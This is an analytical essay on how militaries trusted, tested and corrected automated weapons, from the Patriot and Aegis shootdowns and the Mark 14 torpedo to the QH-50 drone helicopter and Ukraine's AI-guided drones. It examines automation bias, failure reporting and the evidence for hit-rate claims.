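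Army general Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory to find out why the crews had trusted the Patriot system so completely. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions and training emphasized "rote drills" over judgment. Patriot's culture encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information.

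Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may be allowed to overrule the machine, but they don't know enough to do so. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that some of the 2003 errors happened in semi-automatic mode, when a person had to confirm the shot. This probably refers to the Tornado, because the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode. If so, requiring human approval did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down.

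Hawley had warned about all this and could be expected to see the shootdowns as vindication, but the investigators' criticisms of the training support him. So does a 2006 trial, in which crews still made similar mistakes far too often after the Army had improved the software. Better training may not be enough, though. Hawley came to doubt that people can stay alert for hours while a machine works correctly and then take over within seconds when it fails.

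### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's similar system, Aegis, defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Like Patriot, it can fire without human approval. But its crews can switch on separate functions, such as automatic identification within one area, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Several qualified sailors also help identify a radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Only two people, working in a van, ran a Patriot engagement. After 2003, the Army tested a new Patriot command post that resembled the combat center on an Aegis cruiser.

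Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Navy organized itself to favor human decisions, while the Army favored the machine's. They quote a Navy training manual that warns sailors that the friend-or-foe equipment may not be working properly. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after Aegis's worst disaster, which may have made the Navy more careful.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew had about four minutes to decide whether to fire. Data from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending toward the ship and identified it as an Iranian fighter. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

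The crew of the *Vincennes* may have misread the information from Aegis. The display didn't show how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare altitudes at different times and work out the rate in their heads or on paper during a battle. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call the case an example of bias against automation, which would make it the opposite of Patriot, because people should have trusted the machine more. But that explanation assumes the crew understood the information and rejected it.

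They may also have been looking at the wrong plane. In one reconstruction that Ding describes, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received correct information about the American aircraft, which was descending. They may instead have confused the airliner's distance, which was falling, with its altitude. In either case, the crew needed a clearer display, and telling them to trust the computer more would not have helped.

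We also can't tell from these cases whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer. We would need to know how often each system's crews met an ambiguous contact and how often they judged it correctly.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, blames these accidents on the way the military buys software. He thinks that accounts of them usually start too late, with what the crew did in the last few minutes or how the organization trained its people. Under the waterfall method, a contractor agrees a list of requirements, then writes the software, tests it and hands it over. The people who will use it have little say until the end, when changing the design is difficult and expensive.

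Ding argues that this causes accidents in several ways. Developers build confusing displays because they don't know what users need. They also miss dangers that users would have noticed. And when testing reveals a fault, it may be too late to fix it cheaply. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and training exercises had shown that it had trouble telling friend from foe. The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem.

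An earlier Patriot failure fits the theory even better. In 1991, a software timing error prevented a battery from stopping a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. The error grew as the computer kept running. Specialists knew about it and had written a fix, but didn't treat it as urgent because they assumed crews would restart the computer regularly. Regular contact with the crews might have corrected that assumption.

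The *Vincennes* had a similar history. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served on warships in Vietnam. In the 1970s he argued for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was changing altitude, and he recalls screaming at a boss about it. The Navy's official 153-page report on the shootdown mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

Ding draws on Hawley's work, and the two agree about much of this, including their criticism of the waterfall method. They differ more over how much a better crew could have done. Ding doubts that experienced operators would have made Patriot much safer, because they would still have had bad information and very little time. That is convincing for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, where an officer who remembered which mode the battery was in would not have given the fatal order. But a control that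 clearly separated preparing to fire from firing could also have prevented that accident.

In contrast, Ding describes the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, a military software team, had developed it in short cycles with frequent advice from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours. This shows that working closely with users can help, as Maven's team had found in Somalia, but scheduling flights is very different from deciding whether to fire at an aircraft. The waterfall method has been so common in the American military that it produced successful systems too, so a stronger test of the theory would compare accident rates across many weapons, some that contractors developed by that method and others that they developed in close contact with users.

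### Authority without an order

The Army openly delegated some authority to Patriot. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, with good reason for ballistic missiles, because people could not react fast enough. But Pentagon policy still required "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the term, and officials were satisfied if somebody was sitting at the controls.

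In practice, the software had more authority than the Army intended, partly because it also classified the targets. The Army wanted people to judge whether an aircraft was hostile but gave them a much smaller role against missiles. When the software classified the Tornado and the nonexistent target as missiles, the missile rules applied, and people lost much of their chance to object. Limiting a machine's authority to one kind of case is a weak safeguard if the machine also decides which cases are of that kind.

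People can also defer too much to a tool out of habit, without any weapon or time pressure. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office showed money missing from its branches, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. Nobody needed to order officials to trust the system's figures over the managers' word. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that officials believed the system despite substantial evidence against it, even though this meant believing that hundreds of managers had turned to theft and fraud.

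To test how much people defer to a machine, an organization can insert some wrong answers, as the West Point experiment did, and see how many people catch them. Counting how often people overrule the machine won't show this, since they should rarely overrule one that is nearly always right. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended that training for Patriot crews include surprises. Militaries could use the same test with software that proposes targets, including the kind that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

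An organization can abruptly take authority back from a machine. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily Iraq sent no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

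## How reports of failure reach the people in charge

Some failures are obvious to commanders, as when the Army's Patriot system shot down a Navy F/A-18. Most faults are harder to see, and news of them has to pass through several people before anyone acts. The fault has to occur in use, and a user has to notice and report it. Someone then has to believe the report, engineers have to isolate the cause, and a person with authority has to order a repair or withdraw the tool.

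Feedback from the field fails if any one of several things goes wrong. Trials may be too gentle to reveal a fault that appears in battle. Users may mistake a failure for a success, or for their own error. The developer may decide that the users are incompetent. Engineers may find one cause and stop looking for others, and the officer who understands the problem may have no power over the people who can fix it. All of this happened with the Mark 14 torpedo, the main weapon of American submarines in the Second World War.

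### The secret exploder

The Mark 14 torpedo's designers wanted it to explode underneath a ship, where the hull had no armor. Its Mark 6 exploder sensed how a steel hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead without contact. The exploder also had a contact mechanism for direct hits. The crew set the torpedo's course and depth, but the exploder determined when the warhead went off.

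The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, began developing the magnetic exploder in 1922 and fired two live shots at an old submarine in 1926, using experimental torpedoes. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau of Ordnance's official history, mentions only the shot that sank the submarine, on May 8. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes a photograph of the other, in which a trail of bubbles passes beneath the target without an explosion. Officers behaved as though one sinking had settled the matter, and fired no more live torpedoes with the exploder at a target before the war. The Bureau's history was written after the war, so its omission doesn't prove that officers in the 1930s had forgotten the failure.

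Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each, and the Navy wanted its practice torpedoes back undamaged, so it swapped the warhead for a water-filled head and set the torpedo to run under the target ship. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and the Navy counted a pass beneath the ship as a success.

Few sailors knew the magnetic exploder existed. The Bureau kept it secret so that enemies could not develop countermeasures, although Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders before the war. The Bureau gave the fleet a dummy version without the magnetic feature and issued the real one only in the summer of 1941. Newport had reported in 1939 that some exploders were going off too early. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers weren't testing the device properly. The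 Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

### Torpedoes that ran too deep

On December 24, 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes and hit nothing. Other captains had similar results, and in late January the Bureau sent a torpedo expert, Lieutenant Commander Walker, to Pearl Harbor. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) quotes a staff officer who prepared a torpedo while Walker watched. Walker turned its gyroscope backwards, which could have sent the torpedo off course, but the officer noticed and corrected it. By the officer's account, Walker found no fault in the crews' procedures but blamed them in his report anyway. The officer was hardly neutral, but even if his account is wrong, Walker's visit could not have shown that the torpedo worked, because his team did no test firings.

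According to F. J. Milford's technical history for the Naval Submarine League, tests at the Bureau's own station in Newport in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 torpedo ran four feet deeper than its setting, but nobody told the submarine commands. The Bureau ordered new tests early in 1942, got the same result and warned the whole submarine force on April 29, but the torpedo was actually running about ten feet too deep.

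Newport had missed the error because of how it measured depth. The torpedo estimated its depth from water pressure, but water flowing past a moving body changes the pressure on its surface, and the effect grows with the square of the speed. At the nose, where the flow stops, the extra pressure is equivalent to 39 feet of depth at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. Along most of the body, the pressure is somewhat lower than in still water. The Mark 14's sensor was in the tail, where the pressure was too low, so the torpedo underestimated its depth and steered down.

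Newport checked the torpedo's depth with a recorder in the practice head. When the torpedo was moving, the pressure at the recorder was too low by almost the same amount as at the torpedo's own depth sensor, so both instruments gave nearly the same wrong depth. Testing the recorder in a tank of still water would not have revealed the error. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, but when the holes showed a different depth from the recorder, it trusted the recorder. The practice heads were also lighter than the newer warheads, so torpedoes carrying those warheads ran even deeper.

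In 1938, practice torpedoes fired by destroyers off California had surfaced with mud on their heads. This was a warning, because the water was 90 feet deep, but the Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines in Western Australia in the spring of 1942, believed his captains. On June 20 he ran his first test, having the submarine *Skipjack* fire at a fishing net. American submarines had by then fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, by a former commander of US submarine forces, reports that a torpedo set for 10 feet cut the net at 25 feet. Other shots gave similar results. The Bureau objected that Lockwood's torpedoes were badly balanced, so he changed the practice heads and repeated the test. The torpedoes still ran deep. Admiral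 King then wrote to the Bureau demanding a correction, and on August 1 the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran ten feet too deep.

### Premature explosions

Captains could now compensate by setting torpedoes to run shallower, but this exposed another fault. Deep torpedoes had often passed too far below the hull for the exploder to react. Shallower ones entered the ship's magnetic field from the side and could explode 50 feet short of the hull. Through a periscope, the column of water looked like a hit, so some captains reported sinking ships that were undamaged.

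Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that submarines in the Pacific claimed 211 ships in 1942, while Japanese records later confirmed only 109. Premature explosions probably explain only part of the difference, since many attacks took place at night, when results were hard to see.

The exploder's reliability also depended on location. It responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, which are sharpest beneath a ship where the earth's field points steeply downward, as at Newport. Nearer the equator, where many American submarines were fighting, the field is flatter and the exploder was less reliable. The Bureau issued complicated instructions for different latitudes. Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, but the Bureau concluded from combat reports that no more than 2% did.

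Those reports were unreliable, partly because some captains falsified them. The Navy was short of torpedoes and had told captains to rely on the magnetic exploder so that one torpedo might be enough for each ship. *Sargo*'s captain had the magnetic feature disabled on his first war patrol and got into considerable trouble for it. Cox writes that nearly all captains who suspected the exploder asked permission to disable it. When their superiors refused, some did it secretly. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, many left port with the exploder active and disabled it once out of sight of land. Some who had disabled it exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to justify firing more torpedoes at each one.

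Captains who disabled the magnetic feature may well have saved their own attacks, but they made the fault harder to prove, because officials could not tell from their reports which torpedoes had relied on it. If disabling it improved a captain's results, the Bureau could have credited those hits to the exploder.

Lockwood moved to Pearl Harbor in early 1943 and took the complaints to Washington. He told a conference of submarine officers that the Navy should give them a boat hook for tearing open enemy hulls if the Bureau couldn't supply torpedoes that worked. On April 9 the submarine *Tunney* had fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers, and seven that should have hit exploded early. Lockwood also received decoded Japanese radio messages that described premature explosions. The messages were especially good evidence because the Japanese crews had no stake in whether the Bureau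 or the captains were right.

On June 24, 1943, Admiral Nimitz ordered his submarines to disable the magnetic feature. (The Bureau's history gives July 24, but Cox and Milford both give the June date.)

The order did not cover the submarines in Australia, now under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led the exploder's early development at Newport. Christie kept the magnetic feature in use and told crews not to tamper with it. Pride may explain some of this, but according to the Bureau's history, he feared that if his command gave up too, the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war. He was right to worry, because the fleet distrusted the improved versions that were ready that fall. But his crews had to keep risking their lives with an unreliable weapon to keep the idea alive. Christie eventually gave in, and wrote in his diary, "We are licked." Milford dates his decision to that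 December, while the Council of American Ambassadors gives March 1944.

### Perfect shots that failed

With the magnetic feature disabled, submarines depended on the contact mechanism, which also often failed. On July 24, 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker and then fired one torpedo after another at it under nearly perfect conditions. Eleven were duds. *Tinosa*'s captain, Lieutenant Commander Daspit, took the last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found it in good condition.

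Lockwood had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii, and a diver helped recover one that failed to explode. His staff also dropped warheads filled with concrete onto a steel plate from 90 feet. Seven of the first ten exploders failed when the warhead struck squarely, as it would in a perfect shot, but exploders worked when it struck at an angle.

The Mark 14 torpedo's firing pin had to slide sideways along guides as the torpedo crashed to a halt, and a hard impact could jam the pin or bend the guides. The same mechanism had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots. The forces grow with the square of the speed, so they were about 1.9 times as great. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter pins, and on September 30 the submarine *Barb* left with 20 modified torpedoes.

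The Bureau did better this time. It found the same fault in its own tests in Chesapeake Bay and combined the fleet's lighter pin with a stronger spring. Milford thinks one submariner overstated the fleet's role by saying it solved all three problems without help.

The Bureau had also received misleading evidence. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. Even with the same equipment in the same waters, some captains hit with over 60% of their torpedoes and others with less than 10%. Bad shooting must therefore have caused some of the misses, but it could not explain why torpedoes had made holes in a net 15 feet lower than they should have.

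### How long each fault lasted

Strictly, the detection delay begins when the Navy issued the weapon, which was the summer of 1941 for the magnetic exploder, but the table starts on December 7, 1941, when the United States entered the war and heavy use began.

| Fault | Date of action | Delay since December 7, 1941 | Time since the previous fault was addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running too deep | August 1, 1942 | 7.8 months | – |
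| Magnetic exploder | June 24, 1943 | 18.6 months | 10.8 months |
| Contact exploder | September 30, 1943 | 21.8 months | 3.2 months |

For Christie's submarines, the delay for the magnetic exploder was about 24 or 27 months, depending on which date is right.

The Navy dealt with the faults one after another, so the total delay was 21.8 months, the sum of 7.8 months for the first fault and the 10.8 and 3.2 months in the last column. It fixed the contact exploder about three months after disabling the magnetic feature, but had spent the previous 18 months on faults that helped to hide the contact exploder's defect. If Newport had tested the depth control and both parts of the exploder separately, its engineers could have worked on all three at once. The total delay is close to the 21 months in the fielding model's example, where testing first was better because the response was so slow.

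The Navy needed to repair the torpedo faster, but not necessarily to withdraw it in 1942. Submarines sank 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping between December 1941 and August 1943, and Milford thinks the magnetic exploder may have been responsible for a large fraction of those sinkings.

### The QH-50 drone helicopter

The QH-50's failures were much easier to notice, because the small unmanned helicopter fell into the sea. By the mid-1950s, American destroyers could detect submarines several miles away but had no reliable way to hit them at that distance. The QH-50 could fly out and drop homing torpedoes. An officer on the ship steered it by radio, so, like the TDR-1, it was not strictly autonomous.

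The drone's champion was Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the Navy from 1955 to 1961 and was alarmed by the growth of the Soviet submarine fleet. *Innovation from the Sea*, a thesis on the Navy's unmanned aircraft, draws on a 1970 investigation by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The office found that the Navy had cut the drone's development from seven years to three to keep up with Burke's program of refitting old destroyers. Burke also chose a 1940s control system made for target drones. His successor slowed the program because of faults in the controls, but the drone still joined the fleet in 1963.

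By June 1970 the Navy had lost 411 of its 746 drones, or 55%, according to Naval Gazing's *DASH* (2026). Electronic failures caused about 80% of the losses. Most of the control system had no backup, so one broken part could bring down the drone. The operator got no signal showing whether the drone had obeyed a command, and had to watch the radar for a change of course.

The Navy had expected the drone to be cheap in wartime. It cost about $100,000, while the rocket booster that could carry a torpedo instead cost about $5,000, so a drone that survived 20 attacks would pay for itself. But drone operators needed far more practice than rocket crews. In 1968 the Navy lost one drone for every 80 hours of flight, or $1,250 worth of aircraft per hour.

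The Navy heard about these losses, but reporting them was a burden. Every crash led to a detailed accident investigation, so destroyer captains avoided flying the drone. Their crews then got less practice and crashed more often.

Nobody had both the responsibility and the power to fix the problems with the Navy's DASH drone helicopter. In a 1970 letter published in the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *How The Navy Failed DASH*, Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson complained that ship officers operated the drone while aviators administered it, and that the command paying for it didn't control its use. Operators left after about two years and had no simulator for practicing emergencies. In 1964 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had asked for a permanent training staff. The head of the Navy agreed, but asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara for extra posts instead of moving people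 from other work, and didn't get them. In December 1966, more than three years after most of these problems could have been seen at sea, McNamara refused $31 million to repair the drones, citing their losses and poor performance. The Navy had removed the drones from its ships by 1971.

Japan bought 17 of the drones, flew them until 1977 and reportedly lost only three. Better maintenance or electronics may explain the low losses, but we can't compare the loss rates without knowing how many hours the drones flew.

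*Innovation from the Sea* blames the QH-50's failure for much of the Navy's later reluctance to use drones, quoting a verdict on "the bad taste it left in the Navy's mouth". This is plausible for destroyer officers, but the Navy faced other obstacles. In the late 1970s it dropped a plan for a new ship-launched drone after the estimated cost reached $1 billion, and carrier aviators had competed with ship officers for the same money. The Navy also still had enough interest in drones to fly more than 30 reconnaissance missions with them from the carrier *Ranger*, beginning in November 1969, but it ended the trial after heavy losses and problems fitting the drones into flight-deck routine.

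The Navy eventually learned from the QH-50. When it put the Pioneer drone on ships in the 1980s, it staffed the units with naval aviators and sailors trained in aviation. It has been slower to stop building drones before testing them. The Pentagon's inspector general has warned that the MQ-25, a newer drone for aircraft carriers, could be delayed and cost more if the Navy makes production decisions before testing it.

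### Shortening the delay

An independent test must not share the original test's sources of error. Newport could not have found the fault by repeating its tests with the same depth recorder, but the holes torpedoes left in a net revealed it. The Bureau of Ordnance was also responsible for the proximity fuze, whose makers kept testing samples under realistic conditions as production grew. In 1943 the Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

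Users also need a way to bypass the developer. Lockwood succeeded because he had submarines to test with and could appeal to King and Nimitz, whereas a captain who complained to the Bureau might lose his command. Ukrainian drone units have a shorter route, since many deal directly with manufacturers. Users can be wrong too, so the developer should be able to challenge their tests, as the Bureau did when it questioned the balance of Lockwood's torpedoes. But the Bureau should have run its own test within days, and instead it took six weeks to admit the error.

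Records that nobody could secretly alter would also have helped. A seal on the exploder, or a log that recorded its setting automatically, would have let analysts compare torpedoes with the magnetic feature on and off. But captains had hidden what they were doing because they expected punishment. If the Navy had added a seal and kept the punishment, some would have left a faulty magnetic feature on. Captains would also have needed permission to turn it off on some patrols and report the results honestly.

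A record can preserve a mistake even when nobody falsifies it. Each torpedo came with a detailed log of its test runs so that the crew could correct for its quirks, but the depths in those logs were wrong because Newport's recorder had measured them incorrectly.

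## Ukraine's move from remote control to machine guidance

Ukraine is the most complete recent example of a state adopting autonomous tools while fighting for its survival. Russia has far more soldiers, so Ukrainian commanders want machines to replace people in direct combat. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls this "an existential necessity". The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

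In the first years of the full-scale war, though, people steered nearly all of these machines. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024. More than 1.5 million were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by radio while watching live video from its camera. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled every machine remotely. The armed forces also began buying drones with AI guidance that year, but they bought only 10,000, about 0.5% of the year's production.

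### Why pilots lose control

A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on a drone's frequencies that drowns out the signals between drone and pilot. Russian forces jam wide areas with equipment that runs on large generators, and they protect valuable targets with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 meters. The pilot of a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour toward such a target loses control for the last 7 to 11 seconds, when the drone needs the most careful steering. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded its Unmanned Systems Forces during CSIS's research.

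Even without jamming, pilots can lose effective control of a drone in the last few seconds before impact. As the drone dives, a hill or building may block its signal. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, and a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels 33 to 50 meters in that time. Some drones avoid these radio problems by trailing a fiber-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and can snag.

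### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance lets software fly the last part of the route. CSIS describes how this works on the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. Before the mission, the crew enters a PIN so that Russians who capture the drone can't use its targeting function. The pilot then flies toward the target area by radio. If jamming interrupts the link, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has left the jammed area.

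The pilot then looks for a target on the video, part of which appears enlarged, and locks the system on to it. From then on the software flies the drone, even if the link to the pilot fails. While the link works, the pilot can still nudge the drone toward a weak spot, such as the thinnest armor on a tank.

A similar module from a company called The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100 and contains a camera and a small computer. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves.

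The army therefore lets software steer the drone, but people still choose the target. However, the pilot may lose the chance to call off the attack. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can lock on from a kilometer away, about 36 seconds' flight at 100 kilometers an hour. In that time, a soldier may surrender or a civilian car may pull up beside a targeted truck.

By contrast, when CSIS studied the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine has used against Russian oil refineries, a person mostly flew its final approach by hand. Such drones fly much of the route on their own, following more than 1,000 waypoints, and some compare camera images with stored satellite images.

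### How much the hit rate rose

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that hit from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is true only if the starting rate was near 20%. Using the midpoints of its ranges, 15% and 75%, the increase is fivefold. CSIS also reports that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which roughly matches those hit rates.

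The figures come from interviews, not from published combat records. CSIS says that several people from different military organizations and companies agreed on them, which is more reassuring if each had counted separately than if they had all heard the same number. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* had also given 80% as a forecast of the hit rate that new drones could achieve "if successful". The manufacturers also had a commercial interest in high figures.

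The definition of success is also unclear. Crews expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", but a hit that close may damage a tank without destroying it. If some of the people interviewed counted only drones that had locked on, they left out the ones that crashed or never found a target. The improvement is probably large, because the software solves a problem at the moment when many drones fail, but 70–80% is better treated as an informed estimate than a measurement.

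Ukraine's Ministry of Defence instead claims, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold "since the beginning of the year". The announcement is undated, and it gives no starting figure, so the number could have risen from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. The increase could also have come entirely from flying ten times as many of these drones, with no improvement in how often they hit.

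### What slowed adoption

It is surprising that an army in mortal danger did not put such a useful $100 module on every drone in 2023. One reason is that some early products had let soldiers down. Skydio, an American company, sent Ukraine its X2 drone, designed around US military requirements from the early 2010s. The X2 could not change frequency when jammed, and its failures hurt the company's reputation with Ukrainian troops. Ordinary FPV drones also disappointed people, including Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team for six months between late 2024 and early 2025. He wrote that he ended his tour "a bit disillusioned", partly because the drones were so easy to jam. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, thinks Jajcay was right at the time.

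Cost also mattered, but the savings depended on the pilot's skill. Suppose a drone costs $400 and the module $100. A typical pilot who hits 15% of the time spends about $2,670 on drones for each hit. With the module and a 75% hit rate, that falls to about $670. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time without help. At 50%, a pilot spends $800 per hit and would save only about $130 with the module. A unit with excellent pilots could reasonably keep its old drones, especially when fitting a new system takes effort. ZIR's kit, for example, takes several weeks to a month to integrate with a new type of drone.

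The savings also depend on getting the parts. China banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine. Many drones still carried analog cameras, which are cheap and reliable but give a poor picture, and some guidance systems need a digital camera.

Habit probably slowed adoption too, but the evidence for this is thinner. CSIS found that soldiers kept sharing intelligence through ordinary group chats long after the military had a better system, Delta, which puts reports from many sources on one map. Drone crews may have been just as attached to equipment they knew. Training on the guidance was not a serious obstacle, since it takes between 30 minutes and a day.

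Recognizing a target is much harder than following one that a person has already picked. Both armies use inflatable tanks, camouflage and nets, and snow or fog can hide a real vehicle. Developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage, as Maven's developers did when Russian tanks appeared in the snow. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee describes software classifying a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the people involved concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

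In the simple model's terms, terminal guidance needs little proof. A module that doesn't work usually wastes a cheap drone that might well have missed anyway, and the crew sees the problem quickly. A drone that chooses its own targets could kill Ukrainian soldiers, and if it has lost its link, people may never find out why they died. Both the harm and the detection delay are greater, so it makes sense that Ukraine has adopted terminal guidance much faster than autonomous target selection.

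### Brave1 and the reward system

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense innovation cluster, brings together soldiers, engineers, officials and investors. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It’s Paying Off* credits Brave1 with building something few countries could copy, though the outlet has links to the Ukrainian government.

Companies also work directly with the people who use their products. ZIR's developers collect complaints from new pilots and change the software in response. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, both before and while the company replaced the X2 with a drone that resists jamming. Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles, takes about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon. Its developers then update every station remotely. The US Navy took much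 longer to fix its wartime torpedoes.

The Defense Ministry also gives developers access to combat footage. A team called Avengers built a large set of labeled images and lets approved companies train their models on parts of it in a secure environment. It keeps a separate set for testing, including images of vehicles under nets or hidden in bushes, so a model can't score well just by memorizing its training images.

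Units also earn points for hits that officials confirm from uploaded video, and they can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Market. Officials can award more points for the targets they most want hit. Manufacturers also learn which products crews choose for themselves, which is better evidence of reliance than the number of drones a ministry has bought.

Confirmed hits don't show how often a drone fails. A unit that hits 20 targets with 100 drones earns the same points as one that hits 20 similar targets with 25. Confirmed hits also don't show whether the first unit's other 80 drones failed because of jamming, bad flying or a faulty module.

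The system also has a particular problem with machine guidance, which matters most when the radio link is gone. The drone's own video may then stop before impact, so a second drone has to film the result, and some real hits will go uncounted. More seriously, nobody may see where a drone went after it locked on to the wrong thing, and a crew that has hit a civilian or a fellow soldier has no reason to upload the video. The ground equipment survives the strike, so it could record every launch and lock automatically. Officials could then compare the hits with everything the crew tried.

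The ministry and Brave1 have also run a more controlled test. Seven companies had to fly a drone two kilometers and lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters, which is outside the range of most portable jammers. The drone then had to hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed.

This was the first large test of these systems under one set of rules, and it is better evidence than the companies' own demonstrations. But a system that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing such a test. The ministry also doesn't mention jamming, decoys or bad weather in its description, so a pass shows that the guidance can work but doesn't show how well it will work at the front.

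It is not yet clear how well this arrangement will survive without its main champion, Mykhailo Fedorov, who started the Army of Drones project in 2022 and later became defense minister. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*, reports that Fedorov has since launched his own project to replace people on the battlefield.

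### From the 2025 assessments to 2026

In early 2025, CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. There were exceptions by then. Ukraine said that AI took over when the drones it used to attack Russian air bases that month lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

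Axe reports that short-range FPV drones began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026. Starting that spring, middle-strike drones repeatedly hit Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the disputed front. Axe thinks this may prove decisive, because an army can't hold positions without trucks to supply them.

The new drones' test results are encouraging but limited. Euromaidan Press reports that the middle-strike drone Bulava hit its target in all five launches of a trial, despite camouflage and heavy jamming. But a drone that hits only 55% of the time would also hit all five in about one such trial in 20. Claims about the whole war need more caution. Washington Technology's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) describes Ukraine recapturing territory with air and ground robots while losing fewer people.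 But Russia was still attacking Kyiv in December 2026, and Ukraine's progress could also be partly due to better tactics, more drones or Russian losses.

The assessments of 2025 and the evidence from 2026 often measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. CSIS used a strict American definition, under which an autonomous system pursues a goal in unpredictable conditions with little or no supervision. A drone that follows a truck on its own after a person has chosen the truck doesn't meet that definition. The biggest changes between 2025 and 2026 were in how many drones did this and how far they flew. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* still reported that the technology could not fully replace the operator.

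Some Ukrainian leaders want to go further. In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets and maneuver on their own, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026). The Defense Ministry opened an AI center called A1 in March 2026, but its staff told LB.ua that they keep a human in the loop (*Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності*, roughly "The question is not how to reach 100% autonomy," 2026). Zelensky has sounded less comfortable, warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

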